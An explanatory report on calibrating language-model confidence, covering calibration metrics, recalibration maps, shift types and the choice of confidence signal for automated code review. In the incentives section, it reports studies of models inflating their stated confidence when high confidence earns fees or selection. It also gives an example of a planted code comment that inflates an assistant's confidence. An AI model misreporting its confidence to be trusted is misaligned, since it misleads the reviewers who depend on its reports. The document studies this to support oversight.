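# Can externally recalibrated confidence be trusted when a model's incentives shift?

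## Confidence, calibration and incentives in language models

A language model can produce, along with an answer, a number for how likely that answer is to be correct. This number is the model's confidence, and people have begun to base decisions on it. Suppose a coding assistant writes a fix for a bug and reports a confidence of 0.9. The team using it ships changes above 0.8 without review and has a person read the rest, so nobody looks at this fix. If fixes marked 0.9 work nine times in ten, the team has accepted a known error rate to save its reviewers' time. If they work only six times in ten, the team is shipping more broken code than it expects, with no warning.

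Rules much like this one are already used at scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 before it can accept a code change automatically. The change must also pass other checks, including a risk score from a separate model and a requirement that every part of it fall into a safe category, such as the removal of dead code. The wider system, in which some purely mechanical edits skip the AI reviewer, has merged more than 331,000 changes. Anthropic's *Code Review*, an add-on for its coding tool, scores each suspected problem from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those at 80 or above, so the harmful error there is a score that is too low, which hides a real bug. Meta is probably not typical, since *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that automation alone had authorised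 only 54 merges (0.07%) in the repositories it covered.

When a model's raw confidence is inaccurate, an outsider can correct it without changing the model. They collect past answers, check which were right, and fit a small function, called a recalibration map, that might turn a raw 0.9 into 0.7. But those answers came from the model in one particular situation, so the correction may not hold when the tasks change, when someone writes prompts to distort the confidence, or when the model begins to benefit from being believed.

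### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if, among the answers given confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a population of answers. For example, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

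Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose assistants A and B each answer ten questions and each gets seven right. A reports 0.7 every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three errors. B reports 0.95 on its seven correct answers and 0.85 on its three wrong ones. B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because every answer marked 0.85 is wrong. The 0.8 rule works poorly for both assistants, sending all ten of A's answers to a person and letting all ten of B's through.

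A recalibration map can help B by turning 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, but it can't help A, because any function applied to A's 0.7 returns the same value all ten times.

### Three measures, and the trouble with bins

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

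$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* of each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

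$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the confidences of the correct and the incorrect answer. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a map that preserves their order does not change it.

| | A: 0.7 on all ten | B: 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins of equal width) | 0 | 0.29 |
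| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The Brier scores are nearly equal, for opposite reasons. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use an old result from weather forecasting that splits the score into reliability (the squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the groups differ in accuracy) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall success rate. Both assistants got seven out of ten right, so the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, while B has a reliability error of 0.2185 and a resolution of 0.21. Recalibration can reduce the reliability error, but it can't create resolution.

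Real systems can closely resemble A. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks and had a second agent, running on the same model, estimate whether each finished patch worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches succeeded. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration map with two fitted parameters, cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. It could not raise the AUROC of 0.58, because it preserves the order of the estimates. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the estimates may be no better than chance at ranking working patches above failed ones. Corrected estimates of that quality will mostly sit near 0.35, so hardly any patch would clear the 0.8 rule, and the team could automate almost nothing despite having accurate estimates.

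ECE also has a weakness, because its value depends on the choice of bins. Bins of width 0.1 separate B's answers at 0.95 confidence from those at 0.85 and give an ECE of 0.29. Bins of width 0.2 put them together, with average confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.7, so ECE falls to 0.22 for the same answers. A wide bin can even hide confidence that is exactly backwards. If a model gives five correct answers at 0.1 confidence and five wrong ones at 0.9, a single bin has average confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so ECE is zero.

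Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few answers that chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy, which ECE counts as error. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the choice of bin width as a trade-off between bias and variance. ECE also falls as the test set grows, even when calibration stays the same, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared form of calibration error from a finite sample without some assumptions.

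Language models favour a few round numbers when stating confidence, which makes expected calibration error (ECE) more sensitive to how answers are binned. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) let six models state any whole number from 0 to 100, and each used between 15 and 28 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When most answers share two or three values, moving a bin's edge slightly can shift a large share of them into another bin. The same GPT-5.2 answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning method, and the Brier score and AUROC are worth reporting alongside it.

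Teams will mostly have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### Where the number comes from

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking the *T*-th root, for an answer of *T* tokens, keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which are fully available for models with downloadable weights but which providers often withhold. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Anthropic has never supplied them, that OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and that Google gave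 only the twenty most likely tokens at each step. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message that ties the refusal to reasoning models in particular. Google has since cut back too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why the probabilities had vanished and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

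Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The coding assistant in the opening case gave this kind of confidence. It requires access only to the model's text, so it can be obtained through any interface. Like any other output, it can be influenced by the wording of the prompt and by training. It is useful only if the model has some internal estimate of whether its answer is correct and the confidence it states follows that estimate. The relation between the estimate and the stated confidence is the model's reporting rule.

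A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a model's answer is correct without relying on the confidence the model reports. Its input is the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The simplest version averages the activations over all tokens into a vector *h*, computes a weighted sum *w·h + b*, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct. Training fits *w* and *b* to answers that someone has checked for correctness and leaves the model unchanged. Probes need access to the activations, which in practice requires open weights or a cooperating provider.

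### What an incentive is, for a model

An incentive exists when some answers or reports bring a higher payoff than others, whether or not the model wants anything. It matters when that difference affects what the model outputs, which can happen in several ways.

A prompt can state an incentive as a scoring rule. Ghosh and colleagues asked models from the Qwen2.5 family either to answer a question or to pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 on average by answering, so answering is better than passing only when *p* exceeds two thirds. The models followed this threshold loosely at best. They still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 under a different prompt. Knowing the scoring rule is therefore not enough to predict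 how a model will behave, and its behavior has to be tested.

Training can also turn an incentive into a habit, which persists after the rewards stop. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, so training towards the score favours guessing, however small *p* is. Sarfati and colleagues make a related point about reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs earn rewards and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a confident error is penalised no more than a cautious one, and calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

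In some roles, reporting high confidence gets a model chosen. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who hears an agent's confidence and decides whether to hand over a task or do it herself. The agent collects a fee whenever she hands it over, whether or not the work succeeds. A language model playing the agent reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It had been told its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance can't explain the result. The prompt also described the game, however, so the experiment is better evidence about payoffs that a model can read than about a deployment in which nobody mentions them. Selection can still favor high reports in such a deployment. If companies keep whichever assistant gets the most changes merged, assistants that report high confidence stay in use, whether or not they understand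 why.

An incentive shift is a change in any of these: in the instructions, in the deployment, or in the training reward.

### Three ways for a correction to fail

Suppose the team fits its map in the spring, but by autumn, fixes with a raw confidence of 0.9 work less often than the map predicts.

A recalibration map can become inaccurate because the mix of questions changed, even if the assistant reports confidence exactly as before. Suppose fixes marked 0.9 work 95% of the time in familiar code and 60% of the time in unfamiliar code. A map fitted on an even mix of the two converts 0.9 to 77.5%. If four fifths of the work now involves unfamiliar code, only 67% of fixes marked 0.9 will work. This is a conditional shift, a change in how often answers with a given confidence are correct. A new mix of questions does not always cause one. If both kinds of fix had worked 77.5% of the time at 0.9,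 the map would have stayed accurate.

Perhaps someone manipulated the input. For example, a contributor adds a code comment claiming that a senior engineer has verified the change, and reading it raises the assistant's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9. Past frequencies are a poor guide here because the contributor can try different wordings and submit the one that pushes a bad change over the threshold.

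The model's own reporting of confidence can also change, even when the questions stay the same and no one tampers with anything. Arghal and colleagues also gave their model real multiple-choice mathematics questions. When they asked for its confidence directly, answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or above were correct 86.8% of the time. Inside the game, where high confidence brought in fees, such answers were correct 74.0% of the time.

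Refitting the map can repair this last kind of failure, depending on how the reporting rule changed. If the assistant now writes 0.9 wherever it used to write 0.7, and no other answers end up at 0.9, a new map can undo the change completely. If it writes 0.9 both for fixes with a 90% chance of working and for fixes with a 40% chance, in equal numbers, the best any map can do is return 0.65 for all of them. That figure is calibrated, but the team can no longer use it to tell the fixes that will probably work from those that probably won't.

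All three failures look the same in the team's log, where the model reports 0.9 confidence in its fixes but too many of them are broken. To tell the failures apart, someone has to keep the questions and inputs fixed and vary only the model's incentives.

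## Fitting a recalibration map and stating what it assumes

Fitting a recalibration map takes little computing. The team with the coding assistant needs a few hundred past fixes, the confidence the assistant gave for each, and a record of which ones worked. Most of the effort goes into getting these records right, because a map fitted on inaccurate records is wrong from the start.

### Collecting and splitting the answers

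Each record pairs a raw confidence *p* with an outcome *y* of 1 or 0. The confidences should come from the same model, prompt and answer format that the team will use later, since changing any of these can change the confidences. The team also has to decide what "worked" means, because the map will predict whichever outcome the team recorded. Passing the unit tests, for example, is easier than running for a month in production without trouble.

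Faulty labels are easy to miss. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions. Always picking the first option would have scored 100%, but it scored 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options. With free-text answers, the labels can depend on the scoring method. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) labelled summaries by their word overlap with a reference and used a small language model to decide borderline cases. When they used a fixed cut-off instead, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same.

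Some answers also lack a readable confidence. Shen got a usable number from Llama 3.2 1B only 71.6% of the time, and would send the unreadable cases to a person. Afrin and Shihab recorded unreadable confidences as 0.5. Either rule is fine if the team keeps using it after deploying the map.

The team then splits the records, fits the map on one part and tests it on the other. Related questions belong on the same side of the split. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) recalibrates the confidence of models that try to read a secret word from another model's activations. When the calibration and test samples were split at random, recalibration brought ECE close to zero for almost every confidence signal. It worked less well when the test half contained only new words, because words differ in difficulty and the map had been fitted without the new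 ones. A team that expects to work on new repositories should therefore hold out whole repositories.

### Fitting by log loss

To fit a map *g*, one usually chooses its parameters to minimise the log loss on the fitting part:

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln g(p_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-g(p_i))\bigr]$$

A fix given a confidence of 0.95 adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the total log loss if it fails, but only about 0.05 if it works. If two of ten fixes marked 0.95 fail, their average log loss is 0.64, and a map that lowers all ten to 0.81 cuts it to 0.50. The main reason for using log loss, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains, is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. ECE is a poor target for fitting because it can be zero even when confidence is exactly backwards,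 as in the earlier example with a single wide bin.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both of these maps work on log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grow without limit as *p* approaches 1. Temperature scaling divides them by one fitted number, *T*, and converts the result back to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)):

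$$g(p)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

With *T* = 2, a raw confidence of 0.95 has its log-odds halved from 2.94 to 1.47, which gives a recalibrated confidence of 0.81. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away from 0.5.

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. It became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested it on image and document classifiers. On one image classifier, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression, a more flexible method, cut it only to 5.0%.

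Temperature scaling works less well on language models that are often wrong. Dividing positive log-odds by any temperature *T* leaves them positive, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Shen proves that if all confidences are above 0.5 and accuracy is below it, ECE must be larger than 0.5 minus the accuracy, whatever the temperature. Gemma 3 1B, for example, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the lower limit of 0.245. This limit applies when the map's only input is a single confidence number. If the model's token probabilities cover four answer options, dividing all four logits by a high *T* before turning them into probabilities pulls the confidence towards 0.25.

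Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which removes the limit:

$$g(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\bigr)$$

The slope *a* scales the log-odds as 1/*T* does, and the intercept *b* shifts them all by the same amount. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a raw 0.80 becomes 0.42. On the same science questions, Platt scaling reduced Gemma's ECE to 0.030. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) introduced the method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose outputs were not probabilities.

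Minimising log loss over *b* also makes the average corrected confidence equal the share of correct answers in the fitting set. This helps explain how Platt scaling could nearly remove the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex, even though the model's estimates barely separated correct patches from incorrect ones.

Both maps have trouble at the extremes. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team has to replace it with a slightly smaller value, and the choice of value can substantially change other recalibrated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100%. If the team replaces 100% with 0.999999, as Afrin and Shihab did, turning it into 0.79 takes a temperature of 10.4, which also turns a raw 0.95 into 0.57. If the team uses 0.99 instead, a temperature of 3.5 is enough, and the raw 0.95 becomes 0.70.

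A fitting set without errors causes a different failure. If all the recorded fixes worked and all their confidences were above 0.5, log loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the fitted map pushes every such confidence to 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the map can never make the model more confident.

### Beta calibration and isotonic regression

Platt scaling applies the same slope at both ends of the scale. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, introduced a map with three parameters that can treat them differently:

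$$g(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c\bigr)$$

The parameter *b* controls how fast the corrected confidence rises near *p* = 1, where the first term hardly changes, and *a* controls how fast it rises near 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. The formula comes from assuming that the confidences of correct answers follow one beta distribution and those of wrong answers another, then using Bayes' rule to calculate the odds of being correct.

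When the logistic map takes log-odds as its input, as above, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 leaves every confidence unchanged. Kull and colleagues argued for beta calibration partly because the logistic map has no such setting when it takes the raw probability, so it could spoil a classifier that was already calibrated. With log-odds as the input, beta calibration's third parameter is worth having only if the model is, say, badly overconfident at the top of the scale and about right at the bottom.

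Isotonic regression drops the fixed curve. It finds the function that fits the outcomes best, on the one condition that it never decreases:

$$\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(g(p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The solution is a step function that minimises log loss as well as squared error. Suppose the team has ten fixes at each of the confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 4, 6, 5 and 8 worked. The success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.5 as confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.8. A non-decreasing function can't reproduce that drop, so the method merges those two levels and gives both their joint rate. The map returns 0.4, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.8. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) introduced the method to classifier calibration in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*.

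The number of steps is not fixed in advance, so a small fitting set can produce steps that reflect only chance. If the five most confident fixes in that set all happened to work, the map returns 1 for that range, and a single later failure there has an infinite log loss. In practice, people clip the outputs slightly below 1. *Venn predictors and isotonic regression* (Vovk, 2012) cites experiments in which isotonic regression was poorly calibrated and proposes a variant whose calibration is guaranteed if the new cases resemble the old ones.

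### Choosing a map and counting errors

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted several recalibration maps to half of each model's stated confidences and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
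| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

The pattern roughly fits Shen's limit. Temperature scaling does as well as any other method on MMLU, where the raw error is moderate, but leaves a large error on the other three. Two other recent studies favour a map with an intercept. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five open models and found Platt scaling more consistent than temperature scaling or isotonic regression. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), whose task is close to our team's, found temperature scaling generally ineffective and the other two methods about equal.

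In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), isotonic regression usually calibrated token probabilities better than temperature scaling did. The paper tested five open models on mathematics problems, and the probabilities they gave to the tokens of their final answers were so bunched near 1 that a single temperature often fitted them badly. For Qwen3 4B on a hard set of problems, isotonic regression left an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.131 for temperature scaling.

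Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with only 50 labels, even for isotonic regression, but their easier problems needed more labels than their harder ones because overconfidence shows up only in errors. Fifty answers contain about 32 errors at 35% accuracy but only about three at 94%, which is too few to fit a map reliably. A team whose assistant is usually right therefore needs more labels than one whose assistant often fails. When labels are very scarce, a map with fewer parameters may help. With 16 labelled answers from the task at hand, Afrin and Shihab's one-parameter temperature maps lowered the Brier score by 0.171 on average and their two-parameter Platt maps by 0.136, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

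For stated confidence, Platt scaling on a couple of hundred answers is a sensible default. The team should check the fitted slope before using the map, because a negative slope would reverse the ranking of answers by confidence.

### Why a map cannot add information

A strictly increasing map gives a higher output whenever the raw confidence is higher. With *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ as in the definition of AUROC, the proof that *g* leaves it unchanged takes two lines:

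$$s^{+}>s^{-}\iff g(s^{+})>g(s^{-}),\qquad s^{+}=s^{-}\iff g(s^{+})=g(s^{-})$$

$$\Pr\bigl(g(s^{+})>g(s^{-})\bigr)+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl(g(s^{+})=g(s^{-})\bigr)=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Shen concludes that any set of answers kept by a cut-off on the corrected scale could also be kept by some cut-off on the raw scale. The map therefore gives the team no better way to pick out good fixes. It only makes the threshold match the actual probability that a fix scored at that level is good.

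Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because it merges levels. When the map ties a pair of answers, the pair's contribution to AUROC falls by half a point if the raw confidence ranked them correctly and rises by half a point if it ranked them wrongly. In the example with forty fixes, merging 0.7 and 0.8 raises AUROC from 0.641 to 0.653. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) showed in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* that the method amounts to filling in the dents of the ROC curve. AUROC is the area under that curve, so it can't fall on the fitting data. It can fall on new data if the merged levels were in the right order and only looked wrong by chance. Merging also leaves fewer possible thresholds. Across Shen's 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidences from 20.2 to 5.3.

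A Platt slope near zero has almost the same effect. With *a* = 0.005 and an intercept that corresponds to 0.80, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.802 and a raw 0.60 becomes 0.800. The order is technically preserved, but rounding to two decimals removes it, and a threshold of 0.81 would send every fix to a reviewer. The slope was below 0.01 in 20.3% of Afrin and Shihab's fits. They fitted each map on only 24 answers, and in the fits with these low slopes, nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong.

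If the slope isn't constrained, it can be negative, and the map then reverses the ranking of answers by confidence. Ma and colleagues report a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3 4B on a set of easy problems where it was right 94% of the time. The signal was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. ECE still improved by 45%, to 0.032, so a team that checked only ECE would have accepted a map that gives the highest confidence to the answers with the lowest raw signal. The raw signal may really have been higher for wrong answers, but with so few errors, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

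### When the map is valid

A map estimates how often answers with a given raw confidence were correct when the team collected its data. Write *S* for the raw confidence and *Y* for the outcome. In the fitting data that frequency is

$$\eta_{\text{fit}}(s)=\Pr\nolimits_{\text{fit}}(Y=1\mid S=s)$$

and the map is an estimate of it, *g*(*s*) ≈ η_fit(*s*). If the estimate is exact and strictly increasing, the corrected confidence is calibrated in use exactly when

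$$\eta_{\text{use}}(s)=\eta_{\text{fit}}(s)\quad\text{for every confidence } s \text{ that occurs in use.}$$

Guo and colleagues stated a stronger condition, that the data for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The map stays accurate even if the assistant reports 0.9 twice as often as before, as long as the same share of fixes marked 0.9 still work.

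The frequency depends on the model, the task and the prompt together. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first barely changes the model's confidence, while the second lowers a raw 0.95 to 0.58. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, regard this dependence on the dataset as the method's main drawback. A map fitted on one task sometimes makes calibration worse on another.

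### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians distinguish shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. The table uses invented numbers for 200 fixes, each with a raw confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6. In the fitting data, 80% of the fixes rated 0.9 worked, as did 40% of those rated 0.6, so the map turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4.

| | Worked at raw 0.9 | Worked at raw 0.6 | Worked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
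| Fitting data | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60% |
| Covariate shift | 32 of 40 (80%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 48% |
| Label shift | 40 of 75 (53%) | 20 of 125 (16%) | 30% |
| Conditional shift | 100 of 150 (67%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60% |

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here the only input is the confidence. Low values have become more common and accuracy has fallen, but the map is still exactly right. The term can mislead, though, because real inputs contain much more than a confidence. The earlier move towards unfamiliar code was a covariate shift in the full input, because the success rate within each kind of code never changed. But the relation between confidence and outcome did change, so it was a conditional shift for the map, which receives only the confidence.

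In a label shift, the share of correct answers changes, but the distribution of confidence within correct answers and within wrong answers stays the same. Two thirds of the working fixes in the table still have a confidence of 0.9, and so do a quarter of the failures. Both of the map's outputs are now too high, because the odds of success at each confidence have fallen to the same fraction, two sevenths, of their old value. The team can correct for this by subtracting 1.25 from the map's log-odds, and the only new information it needs is the overall success rate.

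Label shift is technically a special case of conditional shift, named separately because it is so easy to repair. In general, the team can't know the pattern of a conditional shift without new labels. Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme example in which half the answers have a confidence of 0.25, half have 0.75, and both figures are accurate. The success rates then swap, which makes every confidence wrong by 0.5. A dashboard tracking overall accuracy and the spread of confidences would show nothing unusual, because accuracy is still 50% and the spread is the same.

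They also tested the standard repairs on data built from the scores that twelve language models gave to other models' answers. For covariate shift, the repair gives more weight to answers in the fitting data that resemble the new ones. This matters when the fitted curve has the wrong shape, because such a curve is accurate only where it had plenty of data. In a case designed to have this problem, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. For label shift, correcting for the new success rate lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.173. Under a pure conditional shift, weighting made almost no difference, with a score of 0.313 compared with 0.314 for plain Platt scaling.

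A changed reporting rule belongs to this last kind. Let *e* be the model's internal estimate that its answer is correct, and suppose it reports *s* = *r*(*e*). Then

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(Y=1\mid e)\,\big|\,r(e)=s\bigr]$$

The success rate at a reported 0.9 is an average over all the internal estimates that the model reports as 0.9. If *r* changes, different answers enter that average, and the success rate generally changes too. In the last row of the table, the assistant has produced the same 200 fixes as in the first row, but it now reports 0.9 for half of those it used to mark 0.6, perhaps because high confidence gets its changes merged. The map still turns 0.9 into 0.8, but only 67% of the fixes now reported at 0.9 work. Giving more weight to old fixes that resemble the new ones can't correct this, because the old and new fixes are the same.

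## Choosing between token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

A recalibration map can't add information, so the choice of input often matters more than the choice of map. The team with the coding assistant could use token probabilities, stated confidence or a probe's output as the input. It makes sense to compare these first on ordinary data, where nobody gains from a distorted number.

### Token probabilities

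Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to write. They also exist for every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, whereas someone has to ask for a stated confidence. They need only the few hundred labels that any recalibration map needs.

The user has to decide which tokens' probabilities to use. On a multiple-choice test, they usually use the letter of the chosen option. For a written answer, they can use only the tokens in the answer or those in the whole response, including the reasoning.

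A token probability measures how likely the model was to write certain words, not how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose the model concludes in its reasoning that a bug is in line 40. It is then almost certain to write "line 40" in its answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The evidence fits this explanation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions in a few words without reasoning first. Its average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 of its stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. On trivia, the answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.825 for stated confidence. Including the reasoning tokens' probabilities may help. Sarfati and colleagues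 did this with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and got an AUROC of 0.752.

Calibration follows a similar pattern. On a ten-option knowledge test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the ECE of stated confidence was 0.286 to 0.582 higher than that of token probability in every model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the reverse on mathematics problems that required step-by-step solutions, where token probability had an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75 and stated confidence 0.15 to 0.36. The two studies used different models, so answer format may not be the only reason their results differ.

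Training a model to follow instructions tends to make its token probabilities overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 before the training and from 0.11 to 0.42 after it, with the trained models run in their usual chat format. A good calibration figure for a base model therefore doesn't carry over to the assistant built from it.

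### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes one line in the prompt and a few extra output tokens. Like token probability, stated confidence needs labels only to fit the recalibration map.

It is usually better to ask for a model's confidence after it has answered. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence both before and after each answer. On mathematics, asking afterwards lowered the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77. Gains elsewhere were mostly smaller, and on logic questions these two models' AUROC was higher for confidence stated before the answer.

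The most damaging fault of stated confidence is saturation, where a model gives nearly every answer the same high number. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions. On average, they stated a confidence of at least 95% for 91.7% of their answers. Two never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

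An AUROC slightly above 0.5 can look more useful than it is. Suppose a model states 100 for almost everything and 90 for the rest, and that the 90s include 15% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. Its AUROC is

$$0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.15-0.03)=0.56$$

A threshold between the two values catches only 15% of the errors, and no map can improve on this.

Cacioli also tried replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories, which made things worse. Five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy, possibly because the prompt asked them to classify their confidence but never clearly told them to answer the question. Larger models can use more of the scale, as Gemma 3 27B did in Kumaran and colleagues' study, but not all of them do. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many ratings of 100.

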